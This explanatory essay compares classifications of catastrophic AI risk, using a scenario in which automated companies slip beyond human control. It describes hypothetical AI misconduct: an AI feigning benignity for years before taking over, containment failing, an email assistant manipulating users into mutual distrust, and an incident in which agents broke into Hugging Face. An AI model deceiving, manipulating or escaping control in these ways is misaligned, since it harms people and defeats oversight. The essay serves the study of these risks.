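In one scenario, companies adopt AI assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. The assistants soon do most of the managers' work, and a related AI program writes the assistants' upgrades. Firms that insist on employing people close because they cannot match their rivals' prices. Output grows enormously, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Automated companies in construction, freight, manufacturing and other industries then begin to trade with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Their board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or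 merely appease them. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the companies too much to switch them off, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Nobody in this story intends any harm, and no single AI seizes power.

A good classification has categories that do not overlap, covers the known cases, leads different people to the same answer and suggests a defence. Critch and Russell show why full coverage is not enough by imagining that disasters are classified by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster would fit into one of two categories, and people would agree on which, but nobody would learn anything about prevention.

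### How the AI became dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, argues that handling a dangerous AI properly requires understanding how it became dangerous. He classifies the pathways by four causes and two stages, before and after deployment. Three of the causes are external to the AI, and the fourth is the AI changing itself.

| Stage | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
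|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An army builds a cyberweapon | Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | An AI develops its own goals while improving itself |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses an AI's goal | An AI misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray changes one bit of memory | An AI pretends to be benign for years, then takes over |

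Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most important danger, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of flaw. He adds that critics who dismiss AI risks as side effects of poor design cannot use that argument to dismiss a machine built to do harm.

He concedes that most problems fit several categories, so he lists each where he thinks it is most likely to occur. For an AI that improves itself, he finds the line between the two stages so blurred that he suggests dividing by whether the AI has passed human level instead, so this classification by cause relies on capability at one point.

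The automated economy probably belongs under mistakes after deployment, because nobody wanted the outcome and it developed while companies were using the software. But the mistake might have come earlier, when developers trained the assistants to imitate profit-seeking managers. Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy assumes an AI's creators share one intention. The AI systems in an automated economy have thousands of creators with different aims, so there may be no common intention for the outcome to violate.

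### Four sources of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues look for places to intervene, and divide catastrophic risks into four sources:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause devastation.
- AI race: competition pushes companies or countries into using unsafe AI, although this benefits nobody.
- Organisational risks: accidents happen because AI and the organisations that build it are complicated.
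- Rogue AIs: people fail to control an AI more intelligent than they are.

The four sources lead to different precautions. Against malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. Against organisational accidents, they recommend audits and stronger information security. They discuss the automated economy under the AI race, where the remedies include safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. This placement fits because competition drives the scenario, but it draws attention away from the AI's goals, which also matter because the same race might end well if the automated companies valued human welfare above profit.

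The sources also overlap. If terrorists stole a model from a careless company and used it to make a virus, the attack would be malicious use made possible by an organisational failure. Classifying it under only one heading would leave out some of the ways to prevent it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads on behalf of a group of governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews this scheme alongside several similar ones. The automated economy spans two of the Safety Report's categories. The report treats loss of control as a malfunction and disruption of the labour market as a systemic risk, but in this scenario people lose control through that disruption.

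### The AI Risk Repository

So many classifications now exist that researchers have begun to classify them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents into a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wanted to reduce confusion over terms such as "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal data or a government spying on its citizens. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories that December.

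Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's scheme and revised it three times until it fitted their data. The resulting Causal Taxonomy has three questions, each with an "other" option for mixed or unclear risks.

| Question | Answers and their share of the classified risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
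| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18 per cent of the risks, is people intentionally causing harm with AI after deployment. AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment accounts for 14 per cent. The automated economy results from both human and AI decisions, so its cause is "other". Its outcome is unintentional and it happens after deployment, a combination shared by only 2 per cent of the risks.

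That figure shows how rarely earlier authors described such risks, not how likely the risks are. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database covers neither likelihood nor severity. They also accept that dividing causes into human and AI is too simple, because many harms come from the two interacting.

The Causal Taxonomy has no capability levels. Dangerous capabilities appear only as one of 24 subdomains in a separate classification by type of harm. The repository's list of its 20 most cited documents includes the papers by Yampolskiy and by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not Turchin and Denkenberger's.

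### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. They expect this to show where new risks might appear and which policies would help.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many companies together create an economy that nobody controls |
| "Bigger than expected" impact | An advice chatbot becomes so popular that groups of friends quit work or college together |
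| "Worse than expected" impact | An email assistant wins users' approval by making them suspicious of one another |
| Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system running although employees warn that it harms users |
| Criminal weaponisation | A terrorist group uses AI to attack a city |
| State weaponisation | A government uses AI as a weapon of war |

Critch and Russell designed the six types to cover every possible case. The first type also covers risks that the other five miss, because those five all depend on the intentions of a technology's creators.

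The automated economy is their main example of diffused responsibility. As in an arms race, restraining a single competitor would achieve little. They propose institutions that could observe how AI systems interact across the whole economy and regularly assess whether people could still shut those systems down or redirect them. They compare this to food safety, where a public body has to test for lead because no single diner can notice a small amount in a meal.

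This is the most useful answer so far, because it identifies a job that no existing company has a reason to do. But the boundaries between types can depend on what people knew. Suppose the makers of the email assistant discover that it spreads distrust and leave it running because it is popular. The case moves from "worse than expected" to wilful indifference, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. Outsiders may never find out what the managers knew, so two investigators could easily classify such a case differently. In Critch and Russell's story about wilful indifference, an outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret the company's system.

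### Which combination of failures leads to disaster

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to study accidents. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry.

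Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply this method to an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI capable of starting this process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
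4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The tree joins the six conditions with an AND gate, so preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum connect the tree to possible measures, such as boards that review risky research, restrictions built into the AI, and other AIs that keep it in check.

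They give no probabilities, because the inputs are too uncertain. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be about 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 26 per cent. But the conditions are probably not independent, since a company in a hurry might neglect both containment and goals. If conditions 3 and 4 always occurred together, the 1.6 per cent would double to 3.1 per cent. A long list of requirements can therefore make a disaster look less likely than it is.

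The automated economy does not appear in this tree because it does not require any AI to become superintelligent or take over the world. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. On that assumption, a future in which people live comfortably but make no important decisions would not count as a catastrophe.

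In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a different pathway that fits better, in which important decisions pass to AI, people gradually lose their influence, and realistic ways of recovering it disappear. They stress that each step needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions does no permanent damage while people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. This suggests preserving the means of reversing course, a defence that a list of causes would not suggest. A government might, for example, require food suppliers to show every year that they could operate without their AI.

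In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive. Chin thinks most of the prevention has to come late in this sequence, because people want the starting point, AI that is good at many kinds of work. Such detail is the strength of pathway models, but each pathway describes only one way a disaster could happen.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

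*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity's future, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock. Kasirzadeh argues against the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events whose combined effect is bad. Considering only single events would miss risks like climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission does almost nothing, but together emissions can cause large and possibly irreversible changes.

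Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a hypothetical world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have destroyed trust in public information, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and earlier disinformation keeps people from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

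The catastrophe is accumulative because a healthier society would have recovered from the same cyberattack, even though the attack looks like a single decisive event to anyone who considers only that day. After a real collapse, nobody could test whether a healthier society would have recovered, so people might disagree about which type it was.

One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country, but supply chains and daily life largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

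The other objection is that nobody can track so many small interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simple story about paperclips leaves it out. This is a fair defence of studying accumulation, but it gives regulators little guidance yet because Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds.

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two types of risk. Decisive risks would come under central control, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor each sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. This approach also connects existential risk to everyday harms such as surveillance and disinformation, which researchers often treat separately.

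The automated economy is mainly an accumulative risk, but it doesn't fully fit Kasirzadeh's definition, which includes a triggering event that causes a collapse. People could lose control of the economy without any crisis. Kasirzadeh's distinction also differs from Clarke and Martin's division by speed, which concerns how suddenly AI's capabilities grow. The damage could accumulate slowly even after a sudden jump in capability.

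### How severe and lasting the loss of control is

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, classify only one kind of risk, loss of control. They found that official definitions of the term differ. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* implies that people have no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. Stix and colleagues fear that without a common definition, people will raise the alarm over minor incidents and miss real warning signs.

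One paper plots 12 scenarios from earlier literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). It then identifies three degrees.

| Degree | Description |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, with costs below the level of a national emergency |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain |
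| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction |

This classification works well for recent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count as a deviation, because its known effects fell far short of a national emergency. The classification works less well for the most severe outcomes. An AI that killed half of humanity and permanently ruled the survivors would be neither containable nor the cause of extinction. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact.

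They exclude the gradual disempowerment of humans as too uncertain, so their classification covers the automated economy only if it ends in another kind of disaster. Gradual disempowerment would also have been difficult to include because their method uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. In Critch and Russell's story, the economy booms for years, so an analyst who measured only economic losses might see nothing wrong until people could no longer shut the companies down.

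Sienicki and Sienicki fill this gap by naming three possible endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which can happen even if people remain alive and prosperous. The automated economy could stop at disempowerment or go on to cause extinction once the water ran out.

Severity helps governments decide which dangers deserve most attention, but it does not show how to prevent them. Stix and colleagues derive their defences from a separate analysis. They argue that researchers do not yet understand which abilities lead to loss of control, so people should focus on where they use an AI, what resources it can reach and what they authorise it to do. An AI that schedules repairs at a power station, for instance, does not need permission to shut the station down. Such limits would also help against ordinary faults, which could cause a loss of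 control even if AI were perfectly aligned.

### Seven dimensions at once

Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions instead of giving each a single label. Psychiatrists did something similar when they began to combine diagnostic categories with scales because patients did not fit neatly into the categories.

| Risk | Intent | Competence | Source | Agents | Causation | Reach | Order |
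|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | One | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | Competent | Variable | One | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | One | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Several | Non-linear | Internal | First |
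| Environmental damage | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

"Competent" means that an AI causes harm by succeeding at something dangerous rather than by failing at something useful. Causation is non-linear when feedback or chain reactions can turn a small disturbance into a large one. Reach is external when the harm falls mainly on people outside the activity that caused it. A second-order risk is a consequence of an earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political unrest.

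The advantage is that a defence against one attribute can work for every risk that shares it. Checking customers' identities, for example, may hinder any intentional misuse. For the automated economy, the ratings "several agents" and "non-linear" suggest mapping how AI systems interact and using safety methods designed for complex systems. A single label such as "AI race" would have led to those methods less directly.

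Chin's rating of biological weapons as internal in reach is hard to accept, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making it. Chin also describes the competence and order of gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion, but lists them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Two discrepancies among 42 ratings are not many, but they occurred even though one author applied the same definitions within a single paper.

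### The scenario under the capability levels

Turchin and Denkenberger's table places an economy that no longer needs humans under narrow AI, at the stage of robotic brains, but the scenario spans several stages. It begins with job losses, which the table places under the AI of 2018. It also includes an AI program that upgrades other AI programs. This is self-improvement, so by definition the AI is no longer narrow. By the end, the automated companies together have a degree of power that the scheme assigns only to mature AI, though no single AI holds that power.

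A gradual catastrophe can thus pass through several levels, and its final level is a poor guide to when people could have stopped it. In this case the best opportunity came early, while the assistants were still ordinary business software.

| Classification | Place of the automated economy | Suggested defence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Mistake after deployment, perhaps before | Better design and testing | Interaction between many creators |
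| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Regulation and coordination | The AI's goals |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Between malfunctions and systemic risks | Depends on the category | The link between job losses and loss of control |
| Causal Taxonomy | Other, unintentional, after deployment | Few specific ones | The part played by competition |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | Oversight of the whole economy | Date and likelihood |
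| Barrett and Baum | None | None | The whole scenario |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative | Monitoring in each sector | An ending without a collapse |
| Stix and colleagues | None, unless it ends in another kind of disaster | Limits on access and permissions | Gradual disempowerment |
| Chin | Unintentional, several agents, non-linear | Maps of how AI systems interact | Date and likelihood |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | From narrow AI upwards | Early action, while AI is weak | Competition between firms, unless one uses the second axis |

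### Overlap, coverage and agreement

Categories often overlap, and the ways of avoiding this have drawbacks. Slattery and colleagues keep the categories of their Causal Taxonomy separate by placing mixed cases under "other". That category therefore includes both disasters that humans and AI jointly cause and disasters whose cause the original author never specified. Between a fifth and a third of the classified risks are "other" on each of the taxonomy's questions.

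Coverage, measured roughly by the repository's 24 subdomains of harm, varies greatly. The average framework covers only eight subdomains, while the narrowest covers one and the broadest 20. Only 7 per cent of frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about an automated economy. Some frameworks are deliberately narrow. Barrett and Baum set out to analyse superintelligence, so omitting slower catastrophes limits how their tree can be used but is not an error.

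There is very little evidence on whether two people would classify the same risk the same way. For the repository, a single reviewer classified each risk and discussed difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not formally tested whether independent users would reach the same answers. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91 per cent) when deciding which to include in the study, but that is a different and probably easier task.

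Any future test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Two people who answered the repository's question about timing at random, but in the proportions that Slattery and colleagues found, would still agree 46 per cent of the time (0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25²), mostly because both would often choose "after deployment". If real users agreed on 70 per cent of cases, that would be only 44 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

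Detailed classifications are harder to apply consistently. If two people had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of Chin's seven dimensions, and the chances were independent, they would agree on all seven only 48 per cent of the time. A simple division, such as decisive versus accumulative risks, avoids this problem but gives much less information. Detail is worthwhile if people use each dimension separately, because a disagreement about reach does not affect the defence against intentional misuse.

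Schemes based on accountability and sources of risk are the most useful for suggesting defences, because their categories were chosen for that purpose. They are less helpful for deciding how to spend a limited budget. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk, including the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, are difficult to use directly to prioritise measures. A fault tree with reliable probabilities could be used to rank them, but nobody has such probabilities for a superintelligence.

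### When a danger might arrive

Only capability levels give even a rough idea of when a danger could first arise. People had the motive for malicious use long before AI could help them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Knowing that such groups exist does not show when AI will be capable enough to let one of them kill millions.

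Some of the other schemes mention time, but in a different sense. Yampolskiy's stages refer to the release of a product, which could happen in any decade. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating harm has a time axis without units. The kind of monitoring Kasirzadeh proposes could eventually provide warnings, such as a steady fall in the number of essential services that can run without AI. Unlike a capability test, however, it would mostly detect damage that had already begun.

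Researchers who classify by cause also rely on capability when they discuss timing. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple idea that more capable AI means greater danger, but they still include capability among the conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe on its own, along with autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards.

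AI's capabilities limit how soon the automated economy could arrive. AI can already take over some office work, but companies that supply all their own needs would also require machines that can build factories, move freight and repair one another. A government could watch for those abilities. How soon the economy changed after that would depend on prices, laws and competition, and the classifications by cause and accountability are more useful for studying these factors. Turchin and Denkenberger's two-axis grid can include both kinds of information.
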